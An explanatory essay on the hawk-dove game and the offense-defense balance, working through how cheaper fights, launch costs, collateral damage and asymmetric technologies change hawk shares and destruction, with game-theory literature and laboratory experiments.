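# Cheaper attack in the hawk-dove game: conflict costs, the offense-defense balance and the defences that restore sharing

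## The hawk-dove game and the offense-defense balance

The hawk-dove game models two parties who contest a resource. Each party either attacks to take all of it (hawk) or offers to share it and gives way if the other attacks (dove). Biologists devised the game to explain why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death, and students of international politics use a version called chicken to reason about crises. The outcome depends on the value of the resource, V, and the loss that a fight inflicts on the loser, C. Some restraint survives while C exceeds V, but when C falls below V, attacking is better than playing dove whatever the other side does.

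Because of that threshold, the game is relevant to cyber operations, automated software agents and uncrewed weapons, all of which can make some part of attacking cheaper. Whether they lower the particular cost that C represents is a separate question, and the offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, helps explain why. It is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for given spending on each side.

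### The payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the standard payoffs. Each cell shows what the player named on the left receives.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

When a hawk meets a dove, the dove retreats at once, unhurt, and the hawk takes the whole resource. Two doves split it. Two hawks fight, and since they are equally strong, each is equally likely to gain V or lose C, for an expected payoff of (V − C)/2. Only the loser bears C, so each hawk's expected cost is C/2. Some authors use this cost per fighter instead of C, which halves the threshold. In *Evolution of Cooperation*, the line between the low-cost and the high-cost game falls where the cost equals half the prize, which is equivalent to C = V here.

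The game goes back to Maynard Smith and Price's *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). They wanted to explain why male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and why mule deer hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to explain this restraint, and asked whether it might benefit the individual animal.

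Their first model was a computer simulation rather than a payoff matrix in V and C. In place of Dove it had "Mouse", which retreats as soon as an opponent turns dangerous, and it also included Hawk and three other strategies that were conditional. Winning scored 60, serious injury scored −100, and each dangerous move had a one-in-ten chance of injuring the opponent. Over 2,000 simulated contests, two Hawks averaged −19.5 each, very near the −20 that (V − C)/2 gives for V = 60 and C = 100. A Mouse facing a Hawk averaged 19.5, nearly all of it credit for time and energy saved, so a Mouse did better than a Hawk in a population of Hawks. Maynard Smith (1982) gave the full theory in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, with the two-strategy game as its basic model.

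### Which strategies are stable

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population has adopted it. Let E(X, Y) be the payoff to strategy X against strategy Y. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either E(I, I) > E(J, I), meaning that I does better against I than J does, or those two payoffs are equal and E(I, J) > E(J, J), meaning that I does better against J than J does. Without the second condition, a mutant that equals the common strategy could drift upwards in number until mutants often met one another.

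The players in this account don't have to be rational. Maynard Smith (1989) wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that "natural selection replaces reason". When the players are states or criminals, the account assumes that imitation of whatever has worked, or calculation, takes the place of reproduction. That assumption is less plausible where players are few and seldom meet.

Dove fails the test because a lone hawk in a population of doves gets V, while the doves get V/2. C does not affect this comparison, since the lone hawk never has to fight. Making fights more harmful therefore cannot protect a population of pure doves from hawks in this game.

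In a population of hawks, a hawk expects (V − C)/2 from a contest and a dove gets 0. If V is greater than C, the hawk does better and no dove can invade. If V equals C, the two do equally well against hawks, but a hawk does better against a dove, getting V where another dove would get only V/2. Hawk is therefore an ESS whenever V is at least C. If V is less than C, hawks lose on average when they fight one another, so a dove does better by getting 0.

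With neither pure strategy stable when V is below C, a mixture takes over. Let p be the hawk share, the fraction of hawks in the population. A hawk then expects p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, a dove expects (1 − p)V/2, and the hawk's advantage over the dove works out to

(V − pC)/2.

Hawks do better than doves when their share of the population, p, is below V/C and worse when it is above, so the share moves toward V/C. With V = 60 and C = 100, the population settles at 60% hawks.

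The formal test gives the same answer for a single player who attacks with probability V/C. Every strategy earns the same against such a player, so the tie-break decides. Against a mutant who attacks with some other probability q, the V/C player earns C(V/C − q)²/2 more than the mutant would, which is positive whenever q differs from V/C. The mixture can therefore be a population of fixed types or a population of individuals who each attack with probability V/C. At 60% hawks, everyone averages 12, compared with 30 if everyone shared.

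### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

When C exceeds V, a player's outcomes from best to worst are robbing a dove (V), sharing (V/2), yielding to a hawk (0) and fighting, which has a negative expected payoff. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A player does best by playing dove against a hawk and hawk against a dove. Looking reckless is therefore useful, because a player who convinces the other that an attack is coming gets the whole resource without a fight.

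When C is below V, a player facing a hawk does better by fighting than by yielding, so it no longer has a reason to back down. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which hawk is the better reply to either strategy. Both sides attack and each expects (V − C)/2, even though sharing would give each V/2. With V = 60 and C = 40, each expects 10 instead of 30.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described the reverse shift, from a prisoner's dilemma between states to chicken, which occurs if war is costly enough to make mutual attack the last choice of both. Jervis also warned that wars would be much more frequent if they were less risky and costly, even if every state's first choice were the status quo.

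That last condition points to a motive missing from the basic hawk-dove game, which models greed but not striking first out of fear. Jervis also used the Stag Hunt, in which each player likes cooperation best and defects only for fear that the other will. No player in the matrix above likes sharing best, because robbing a dove gives V and sharing with one gives only V/2. A player who expects an attack in chicken yields, whereas a player who expects defection in the Stag Hunt defects too.

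### What "easier to attack" means

The idea of the offense-defense balance comes from that kind of fear. Jervis wrote about the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. A navy that can protect a country's trade can also cut off a neighbour's. Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones and when the defence has the advantage. Offense has the advantage when it is "easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own.

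Jervis then split the idea into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attack. The answer mostly governs arms races, which die down where defence is cheaper. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike or to wait. The answer governs how dangerous a crisis is. In 1914, according to Jervis, Europe's armies rushed to act because they believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation. The navies prepared to defend because they knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications ruled out an attack on ports. Trenches and machine guns soon proved the armies wrong. So beliefs about the balance can drive behaviour even when they are false, and the balance can differ between land and sea in the same war.

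Later writers have defined "easier" in different ways. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, defines the balance as the ease of conquest. Since conquering is almost never easier than defending, he calls a period "offense dominant" when conquest is merely easier than usual. He proposes measuring the balance by the probability that a determined aggressor could subjugate a state with comparable resources, or by the advantage in resources that an aggressor needs for a given chance of success. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, prefer a cost ratio, which divides what the attacker must spend on forces to take territory by what the defender has spent on the forces that hold it. Formal modellers tend to start with a contest success function, a formula that converts the two sides' investments in arms into the probability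 that the attack succeeds.

These definitions are closely related. Suppose the attacker spends A, the defender spends D, and the attack succeeds with probability θA/(θA + D), where θ measures how far the technology favours attack. If θ is one third, an attacker who matches the defender's spending wins a quarter of the time and needs three times the spending for an even chance. If θ doubles, equal spending wins 40% of the time, and an even chance takes only one and a half times the spending. A change in θ therefore changes both the chance of winning between equals and the cost ratio. A higher θ also makes small shifts in strength more dangerous. Van Evera's example is two states whose force ratio swings from 2 to 1 to 1 to 2. If attackers need a 3 to 1 advantage, neither state can conquer the other before or after the swing, but if they need only 1.5 to 1, the swing reverses which state can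 conquer the other.

Scholars disagree mainly about what the measure should include. Van Evera counts diplomacy, so a defensive alliance shifts the balance towards defence. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, objects that this comes close to a tautology. If peaceful diplomacy is part of the balance, then finding that a defensive balance goes with peace shows little more than that states which try to avoid war have fewer wars. Fearon's narrower measure is more useful for judging a technology because it separates the weapon's effect from the reaction to it.

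Fearon also warns against judging the offense-defense balance by one attacker's success. The test of a new weapon is how attack compares with defence when both sides have it and use it well, and the first user's early successes are poor evidence of that. Germany learned to use tanks before its neighbours did, and this lead changed the balance of power rather than the offense-defense balance, although writers often say that tanks favoured the offense in the 1930s. Both sides had tanks and knew how to use them on the later front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which is usually thought to have favoured the defender.

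### The cost of a fight and the ease of attack

All the definitions share an ambiguity that matters more here than the choice among them. Fearon points out that when Jervis calls attack easier, the word seems to mean both that the costs are lower and that the prospects of success are higher. Van Evera joins the two explicitly, writing that where conquest is easy, aggression "costs less to attempt and succeeds more often". This pairing may be harmless in the history of land warfare, but it is a problem in the hawk-dove game, where C is only the loss from a fight between two hawks. The matrix has no symbol for the ease of attack, because an attack on a dove always succeeds and costs nothing, and a fight between hawks is always an even contest. (A later section distinguishes the separate costs of attacking.) Biologists who extend the game keep the quantities distinct. In *Evolutionarily stable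 payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, Király, Varga and colleagues (2024) let an animal's fighting ability evolve, and that ability determines both its probability of winning and its cost of losing.

A technology can change the conflict cost C or the offense-defense balance without changing the other. Suppose both sides replace crewed vehicles with uncrewed ones that fight exactly as well for the same money. The loser of a battle then loses machines instead of people, so C falls. The odds and the cost ratio stay the same.

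Maynard Smith and Price noted that in their 1973 simulation, by contrast, raising the chance of injury from a single dangerous move from 0.10 to 0.90, while keeping the penalty for injury at 100, would favour pre-emptive strikes and make Hawk an ESS. Presumably the victim of a first blow could seldom hit back. Raising the penalty to 500 and leaving the chance of injury unchanged would instead strengthen the advantage of caution. More effective weapons and more severe injuries therefore have opposite effects, although people call both "more dangerous".

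The ease of attack and the cost of conflict, C, may even rise together. Fearon argues that the European wars of 1648 to 1789 were long contests of attrition, as expected when defence is strong, and that rulers could wage them at the edges of their territory with little fear of being deposed. Between 1815 and 1914 wars were short and decisive, a sign that attack had become easier, but they were also rarer. Fearon explains this by arguing that a decisive war can bring down the loser's regime. Van Evera accepts the deduction but replies that very few policymakers in history ever gave offense dominance as a reason for caution. If Fearon is nonetheless right, C rose as conquest became easier, and the hawk-dove matrix predicts more restraint for the same period in which the theory of easy conquest predicts less.

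## What changes as fights get cheaper

Suppose a new technology lowers C and changes nothing else. While C stays above V, the stable hawk share is V/C, so the share of hawks rises as C falls. Each fight does less damage, but in the basic game total damage still rises until C reaches V. Below that point, total damage falls as C falls.

### Harm peaks when C equals V

Damage occurs only when two hawks meet, and the loser then bears C. Huang and Wu (2022), in *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies*, give the frequency of such meetings. If each side attacks with probability V/C, two hawks meet with probability (V/C)². The average destruction per encounter is therefore

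C × (V/C)² = V²/C.

An encounter starts with a resource worth V, and the two sides end up with what remains after the damage. The average payoff is half of V − V²/C, which is

(V/2)(1 − V/C).

When C is below V, everyone is a hawk and every encounter is a fight. Each fight destroys C, so the average payoff is (V − C)/2. The table below sets V at 10, so two players who share get 5 each.

| C | Hawk share | Encounters that become fights | Destruction per encounter | Average payoff |
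|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 6.25% | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 5 |

Halving C from 40 to 20 halves the damage in each fight but doubles the hawk share, which quadruples the number of fights, so total destruction doubles. Halving C again to 10 doubles destruction again, and the damage now equals the whole value of the resource. At that point the hawk share has reached 100% and the number of fights can't grow, so further reductions in C reduce destruction. But C must fall to 2.5 before destruction is as low as it was at C = 40.

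Lowering C leaves everyone worse off, including hawks, as long as C stays above V. A dove never fights, so its payoff depends only on how often it meets another dove. In the stable mixture hawks and doves earn the same, so the average payoff is V/2 times the share of doves, and that share falls as C falls.

A fall in C reduces destruction at first but increases it in the long run, because the hawk share takes time to adjust. Suppose C drops from 40 to 20 while the hawk share is still 25%. Destruction per encounter falls from 2.5 to 1.25, and the average payoff rises from 3.75 to 4.375. But hawks now earn 6.25 and doves only 3.75, so hawks spread until they make up half the population and destruction reaches 5. Anyone who measured the harm soon after the drop would wrongly conclude that it had made the population safer.

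This population doesn't change abruptly at C = V. At C = 12.5, 80% of players are already hawks, 64% of encounters are fights and destruction is 8. Destruction keeps rising as C falls to V, then decreases if C falls further.

At C = 0, a fight gives each player an even chance of winning the resource. A risk-neutral player, who cares only about the average payoff, is indifferent between fighting and sharing. A risk-averse player would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing. Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, counts bearing risk as part of the harm from fighting, along with injury and effort, so a fight can be harmful even if nobody gets hurt. Yee also notes that the convention that owners fight and intruders yield fails once C is below V, because intruders then do better by fighting.

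The falling part of the curve depends on the number of encounters staying fixed. If C fell from 5 to 2.5 and players contested resources twice as often, total destruction would stay the same. The rising part depends on the two sides being unable to negotiate. If they can bargain before they fight, the prediction can reverse.

### When two groups meet only each other

*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) compares a single population, where any player can meet any other, with two groups whose members meet only players from the other group. With two groups, the mixture with a hawk share of V/C still exists while C is above V, but it is unstable. If one group happens to have a few more hawks, members of the other do better by yielding. That makes attacking more profitable for the first group, and the process continues until one group is all hawks and the other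 all doves. No fights then occur, so nothing is lost, but the hawk group takes everything.

Cheaper fights then have a different effect than in a single population, where violence grows before destruction peaks. As C falls from 40 to just above 10, behaviour doesn't change: half of all players are hawks, and they never meet one another. Once C is below 10, members of the submissive group do better by fighting back, so every encounter becomes a fight and destruction jumps from zero to nearly 10.

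Few real groups interact only with another group. In *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016) let a fraction κ of each player's interactions be with the other group and the rest with the player's own. If κ is below one half, the share of hawks in both groups settles at V/C, as in a single population. One group plays only hawk and the other only dove only if κ exceeds both V/C and 1 − V/C. If κ is between one half and the larger of those two values, one group plays a single strategy and the other mixes.

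When C is between V and 2V, complete separation requires the share of interactions that cross the group boundary to exceed V/C, so it becomes harder to sustain as C falls. With V = 10, more than half of all interactions must cross the boundary when C = 20, and more than 80% when C = 12.5. If exactly 80% do, then as C falls from 12.5 to 10, one group stays entirely hawkish while the hawk share in the other rises from zero to 100%, passing 50% when C is about 11.1. Most of the change in behaviour therefore happens over a small fall in C, though no longer in a sudden jump.

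### More than two contestants

Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games*, extend the game to groups of N players drawn at random from a large population. If a group contains no hawks, the doves share the resource equally. If it contains any, the doves flee with nothing and the hawks fight among themselves. With n hawks, each expects

(V − (n − 1)C)/n.

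The total injury is thus (n − 1)C, the same as if one hawk won unhurt and each of the others lost C. With two players, this reduces to the original game.

The threshold follows from asking whether a rare dove can survive among hawks. In a group made up entirely of hawks, each expects (V − (N − 1)C)/N, whereas a dove among hawks gets 0. The dove does better only if (N − 1)C is greater than V. Hawks and doves can therefore coexist only if

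C > V/(N − 1).

With V = 10, the threshold is 10 for two contestants, 2.5 for five and 1 for eleven.

For any group size N, doves die out when the total injury if everyone fights, (N − 1)C, is below V. Doves can therefore survive in larger groups at a much lower injury per loser, C. How well this protects a large group from a new technology depends on whether injuries add up with the number of fighters, as Chen and colleagues assume. If only one loser were injured however many hawks fought, the threshold would be C = V for every group size.

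Chen and colleagues find that the stable share of doves rises with group size, but this doesn't mean that more of the resource survives. A single hawk drives off all the doves, and two or more hawks fight. When V = C = 10, doves disappear if players compete in pairs. In groups of five, the paper's equations give a stable population that is about two-thirds doves, but only about 13% of groups contain no hawk, and fights destroy about 80% of the resource's value on average.

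In a second version of Chen and colleagues' game, doves can defend themselves. If they make up at least a threshold fraction of a group, they drive out the hawks, lose something in doing so, and share what remains. In some cases, doves then take over the population if they start above a certain share of it and disappear if they start below it. For most of the thresholds that Chen and colleagues tried, doves needed a larger starting share when hawks lost less by fighting each other, even though the doves' own losses from defence were unchanged. This is because hawks then do better in groups with too few doves to expel them, and spread from there.

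### Contests of waiting

The cost of a fight is fixed in all these games. In the war of attrition, which Maynard Smith also devised, it depends on how long the contestants choose to hold out. Each side loses c for every unit of time until one gives up and the other takes the resource.

No fixed waiting time can be stable, because a rival who waited a moment longer would always win. The stable strategy is to give up at a random time. If a player holds out for one more short interval, the extra cost is c times the length of the interval, and the expected gain is V times the probability that the rival gives up during it. The player randomizes only if these are equal, so the rival must give up at a rate of c/V per unit of time. This rate is the same however long the contest has lasted, so the waiting time is exponential with a mean of V/c.

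The contest ends when either side gives up. Each does so at rate c/V, so the contest lasts V/(2c) on average. Each side therefore expects to lose V/2 by fighting and has an even chance of winning V, so its expected payoff is zero. Together they waste an average of V, the full value of the resource.

This result doesn't depend on the cost rate c. If V is 10 and each side spends 1 per day, then on average a player is willing to wait 10 days, the contest lasts 5 days and the two sides spend 10 between them. If each side spends only 0.5 per day, the contest lasts 10 days on average and the two sides still spend 10. Individual contests vary widely. In about 14% of them, each side, including the winner, spends more than the resource is worth, and this share doesn't depend on c either.

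In the hawk-dove game, cheaper fights do less harm once C is below V, because fights can't get longer. In the war of attrition, contestants use the whole saving to hold out longer, so even very cheap conflict can still do harm. The harm depends largely on whether a technology lowers the cost of a whole fight or only the cost per day.

The contestants can avoid this waste if one side is certain to hold out for at least V/c, because the other then does best to give up at once and neither spends anything. As with the two separate groups above, a visible difference between the contestants has to determine which one gives way.

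### Experiments with people

All of these results assume that players move towards the strategy with the higher payoff. Oprea and colleagues tested this assumption with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in eight sessions of ten or twelve people. The resource was worth 12 and a fight cost 18, so the predicted hawk share was two-thirds. Every payoff also included a fixed 3. Participants could switch between two options, labelled A and B, at any time during two-minute periods. Earnings accumulated continuously, and a screen showed participants what they were earning and what the others were choosing.

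In half of the periods, each participant played against everyone else in the session. The computer chose the first actions at random, so about half began as hawks. The hawk share reached two-thirds within a few seconds and stayed close to it. By the end of a period, participants were earning about 55% of what they would have earned if nobody had fought, almost exactly the predicted five-ninths. The mix seems to have come mostly from some people playing hawk and others playing dove, rather than from each person switching between the two.

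In the other half of the periods, each participant faced only one half of the session. The payoffs and the screen stayed the same, and nobody told the participants which arrangement was in use. By the end of a period, the hawk shares of the two halves differed by about 60 percentage points. When everyone faced everyone, the difference was 23 points, which is close to what chance alone would produce. Earnings rose to 77% of the possible total and became much less equal. This supports the claim that who meets whom can matter as much as the payoffs, although neither half became entirely hawkish or dovish within two minutes.

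Other experiments fit the predicted hawk shares less well. Benndorf and colleagues used the same payoffs, also in continuous time, and found a mixture of hawks and doves wherever the theory predicts one, but the share of hawks was below two-thirds. In *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game*, Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram (2008) asked 94 students in Bari, Italy, to choose a probability of playing hawk in a version where the predicted probability was one half. Only 5% of the students chose that mixture, while 44% chose pure dove and 26% chose pure hawk.

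Neugebauer and colleagues also asked how each student would respond to a known hawk or dove. About half (53%) made the selfish choice in both cases, yielding to a hawk and exploiting a dove. Another 30% leaned towards dove against either opponent. If people like these dove-leaning students exist outside the laboratory and don't change with experience, the hawk share will stay below 100% even when fights cost almost nothing.

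None of these experiments varied C, so they can't show how people respond when fights get cheaper. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?* They recruited 1,120 adults in the United Kingdom to play once, online and without feedback, for a resource worth 120 points. Each participant faced one of seven costs between 136 and 440 points. The predicted hawk share falls from 88% at the lowest cost to 27% at the highest, and averages 54% across the seven.

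They also varied how long participants had to think. Of those who could take as long as they liked, 31% played hawk, compared with 40% of those told to decide within ten seconds, 24% of those who had to wait a minute first and 22% of those who had to spend that minute writing down their reasons. All four shares were well below the average prediction. The high share under time pressure came mainly from participants who overran the ten seconds, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that quick decisions are aggressive.

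The cost of a fight made much less difference than the theory predicts. Among participants who didn't have to wait, the estimates of Bilancini and colleagues imply a hawk share of 35% at the highest cost and 36% at the lowest. Among those who had to wait, the share rises from 17% to 31%. This increase is statistically significant but only about a quarter of the predicted size. Over the whole sample, the hawk share also rose as fights got cheaper, but the effect narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. It became significant when Bilancini and colleagues excluded people who had overrun the time limit. The evidence therefore points to a real but small effect, mostly among people who had stopped to think.

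Wrong guesses about other people don't explain why so few participants played hawk. On average, participants with unlimited time expected about 45% of the others to play hawk. Someone who believes that earns more by playing hawk at the four lowest costs, yet in each of the four groups fewer than four in ten participants chose the action that paid best given their own guess. The stakes may have been too small for careful calculation, since average earnings were £1.57. Every participant also began with 160 points, so even the most expensive fight left nobody with a loss.

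Feedback is an obvious difference between the experiments. In Santa Cruz, people could watch a crowd and correct their choices for two minutes at a time, and their hawk share matched V/C. The British participants chose once and got no feedback until afterwards. This suggests that V/C is a better guide to what many actors settle on after long experience, such as criminals copying methods that have worked for others, than to a government's single decision in a crisis. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, because Benndorf and colleagues' participants also played in continuous time and still attacked less than predicted.

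In all four experiments, fighting a hawk earned less than yielding to one, which corresponds to C above V. The experiments therefore don't directly test the region where the theory predicts that everyone attacks. Hawk-dove becomes a prisoner's dilemma in that region, and Oprea and colleagues mention an experiment in which Friedman and Oprea had pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma in continuous time. Those pairs cooperated at very high rates. Each player could see the other's action and respond at once, so players could retaliate in a way that a single encounter doesn't allow.

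## Which cost falls, and for whom

In the basic game, C is the only cost, and a hawk risks it only when it meets another hawk. A burglar faces other costs too. Burglary takes tools and time whether or not the house proves easy to rob, and the door may hold. The police may catch the burglar later, and some of the goods may break on the way out. Only the risk of a fight with the householder corresponds to C. A technology can reduce any of these costs without changing the others, and its effect on sharing depends on which one it reduces.

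### Separating the costs

An extension of the matrix, made here for illustration and not taken from a published model, separates these quantities. Every attacker bears a launch cost, k, and an expected retaliation, r, which is the punishment multiplied by its probability. An attack on a dove takes the whole resource with probability s. If the attack fails, the two sides split the resource equally, as they would have without the attack. Fights between hawks work as before. Each cell again shows the payoff to the player named on the left.

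| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 − (k + r) | (1 + s)V/2 − (k + r) |
| Dove | (1 − s)V/2 | V/2 |

Against a dove, attacking beats sharing by sV/2 − (k + r). Against a hawk, the advantage of attacking is lower by C/2. If a fraction p of opponents are hawks, the average advantage is therefore

(sV − 2(k + r) − pC)/2.

Hawks spread while this is positive and decline while it is negative, so the hawk share settles where it equals zero:

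p = (sV − 2(k + r))/C.

If the formula gives a negative number, nobody attacks, and if it gives more than 1, everybody does. When attacks always succeed and there is no launch cost or retaliation (s = 1 and k = r = 0), the formula reduces to the familiar V/C.

### Cheap attempts and cheap fights

Full sharing is stable in this game whenever 2(k + r) is at least sV. C doesn't appear in that condition because, as in the basic game, a lone attacker among doves never has to fight. Lowering k can therefore break full sharing, but lowering C alone can't. Doves were never safe in the basic game, but only because an attacker lost nothing by attacking a dove and always succeeded.

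The table below sets V = 10, s = 0.8 and r = 0.

| Launch cost k | Fight loss C | Hawk share | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 10% | 4.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 40% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 35% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 2.0 |

When the cost of launching an attack, k, is 4, nobody attacks, and reducing the damage from a fight, C, from 20 to 5 changes nothing. When k is 3 and C is 20, 10% of players are hawks. Cutting k to 0.5 raises the hawk share to 35%, and if C then falls to 5, everyone becomes a hawk. Together, these two cuts lower the average payoff from 4.6 to 2, even though both costs fell.

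When hawks are rare, a small cut in the launch cost, k, raises their share far more than an equal cut in the cost of a fight, C. At a hawk share of 10%, the effect is 20 times as large. Every attacker bears k, but an attacker bears C only if it meets another hawk, which happens a tenth of the time, and then loses, which happens half the time. A tool that automates attempts could therefore do more to undermine a mostly peaceful population than one that makes battles less deadly. The difference shrinks as hawks become more common, but a cut in k still has twice the effect when nearly everyone attacks.

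Everyone attacks only if C is at most sV − 2(k + r), so comparing C with V alone also no longer determines whether everyone attacks. This threshold is 2 when k = 3 and 7 when k = 0.5. In the row with k = 3 and C = 5, a fight costs half of what the resource is worth, but most players are still doves.

Low launch costs also make it worth trying attacks that will probably fail. Attacking a dove is worthwhile if the chance of success, s, exceeds 2(k + r)/V. That threshold is 60% when k is 3 and 10% when k is 0.5. This result depends on the assumption that a failed attacker still gets an equal share. If a failed attacker lost that share, the gain from attacking a dove would be V(s − 1/2) − (k + r), and no attack with less than an even chance of success would be worthwhile, however low its costs. The assumption fits a burglar who walks away from a locked door better than it fits a trading partner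 who tries to cheat and loses the relationship.

### Damage to the prize

An attack can also damage what the attacker wants. Let d be the surviving share, the fraction of the resource left intact after a successful attack. The attacker then gets dV with probability s and V/2 otherwise, so a lone attack on a dove pays only if

sV(d − 1/2) > k + r.

If half the resource or less survives, attacking is never worthwhile, even when it is free, because sharing would have given the attacker an undamaged half. With V = 10, s = 0.8, k = 3 and r = 0, more than 87.5% must survive for an attack to be worthwhile. A weapon that leaves 80% intact brings a gain of 2.4 for a cost of 3. One that leaves 95% intact brings a gain of 3.6, so the attack becomes profitable even though its launch cost and chance of success are unchanged. Preserving more of the resource reduces the damage from each attack but also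 removes a reason not to attack. This applies only to attackers who want to own the resource, since a saboteur wants d, the fraction that survives, to be low.

In *War or Settlement*, Chang and Luo (2011) build a model of war around this kind of damage. They quote the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who divided the costs of conflict into the goods a society forgoes when it makes guns instead, the losses among the forces that fight, and collateral damage to productive resources. Losses in combat correspond roughly to C, and collateral damage to 1 − d. Spending on guns resembles k, except that a country pays for its army even if it never attacks. Chang and Luo's result depends on this difference.

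In the model, two equal parties each divide a fixed endowment between arms and consumable goods, and all the goods go into a common pool. If the parties go to war, each one's chance of winning is its share of total arms, and the winner takes whatever remains of the pool. If they settle, each gets what it would have expected from war plus half of the goods that war would have destroyed. Arms therefore improve a party's terms in a settlement as well as its chance of winning a war.

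Chang and Luo assume that destruction grows with arms, at an increasing rate. This discourages arming for a war, because an extra gun destroys part of the prize. A settlement avoids that destruction, so each party arms more heavily to protect its bargaining position. Both parties do better in a war when their arms and the destruction together cost less than the arms they would need to guard a settlement.

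An example shows how this can happen. Suppose each party starts with 10 units and war destroys (G₁³ + G₂³)/128 units of the pool, where G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' arms. In the war equilibrium, each party arms with 4 and the fighting destroys 1, so each expects (20 − 8 − 1)/2 = 5.5. Under settlement, each arms with 4.62 and keeps 5.38, so war is slightly better. If the same weapons become four times as destructive, each party arms with 3.11 for war and 4 for settlement. Settlement then gives each party 6, slightly more than the 5.94 it expects from war.

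In this example, more destructive weapons raise both parties' payoffs because the parties buy fewer of them. Chang and Luo prove the same result for a more general model in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (2017), where more destructive weapons also make fighting less likely. Less destructive technology would have the opposite effects, which agrees with the surviving-share condition above.

But war has the advantage only if destruction rises steeply with arms. If the formula for destruction uses squares instead of cubes, settlement is always better. Settlement also always wins in a single period if war destroys a fixed fraction of the pool, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas assumed in an earlier model (2000). For example, if each party starts with 10 and 80% of the pool survives any war, each puts 5 into arms for war and expects 4, or puts 4.44 into arms for settlement and keeps 5.56. Chang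 and Luo find that war also loses its advantage when weapons protect their owner more than they hurt the rival, because the parties then have no reason to arm more under settlement.

The result depends even more on when the parties choose between war and settlement. Once each party in the first numerical case holds 4 units of arms, each would get 6 from settling immediately and 5.5 from fighting. They fight anyway because Chang and Luo assume that they choose war when they arm and can't change that choice later. Real rivals can usually reopen talks after they have armed, so the model is better evidence that guarding a peace can take a lot of resources than that rivals will prefer war.

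Chang and Luo also summarise an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2014), who varied the price of weapons and whether buying more of them made a fight more destructive. Conflict was most common when weapons were cheap and buying more didn't increase the destruction, and least common when weapons were equally cheap but buying more did. An observer therefore could predict little about the amount of fighting from the price of weapons without also knowing how they affected destruction.

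### When only one side's costs fall

In the cases so far, both sides have gained equally from each technology, but often one side gets it first or can use it better. In Chang and Luo's general model, unequal weapons make it harder to find a settlement that suits both parties, because one party's chance of winning a war may exceed the share it could negotiate.

In the basic hawk-dove game, an advantage for one side can end sharing without causing any fights. Suppose two players, A and B, contest a resource worth 10, and each would lose 20 if defeated in a fight. Now suppose a new technology reduces A's loss to 5. A expects 2.5 from a fight, which is better than yielding, so A attacks whatever B does. B would expect −5 from fighting back and therefore yields. A takes the whole resource without a fight, so counting fights would miss the harm the technology did to B.

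If B then acquires the same technology, B no longer has a reason to yield. Both attack, and each has an expected payoff of 2.5, down from 10 for A. Violence appears only at this stage.

The same happens if A's launch cost falls. In the extended game with s = 0.8, a launch cost of 4 for each side is just enough to keep both sharing. If A's cost falls to 0.5, A gains 3.5 on average by attacking a dove, while B still has nothing to gain from attacking because its launch cost hasn't changed. A then averages 8.5 and B averages 1, whatever the size of C.

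### Why the opponent's behaviour might change instead

In the mixed equilibrium of chicken, if A's cost falls but stays above V, B attacks more often and A attacks as often as before. Both sides randomize in this equilibrium, and each is willing to do so only if the other's behaviour makes attacking and yielding equally good. B is indifferent when A attacks with probability V/C_B, and A is indifferent when B attacks with probability V/C_A, where C_A and C_B are each side's loss from a lost fight. A fall in C_A therefore raises B's probability of attacking and leaves A's unchanged.

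Let V be 10 and C_B be 20, and let C_A fall from 40 to 20. A still attacks half the time, but B's probability of attacking rises from 25% to 50%, which lowers A's average payoff from 3.75 to 2.5. In a single population, the effect of a player's own cost can't be separated from the effect of its opponents' costs, because everyone's costs fall together and everyone's opponents come from the same pool.

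Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that social scientists regularly overlook this kind of effect. Tsebelis called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which means treating a rational opponent like the weather, whose behaviour doesn't depend on one's own. The main example is a game in which drivers want to speed only if no police are around, and the police want to patrol only if drivers speed. If each side settles on one choice, one of them always wants to switch, so in the only equilibrium both sides choose at random with certain probabilities.

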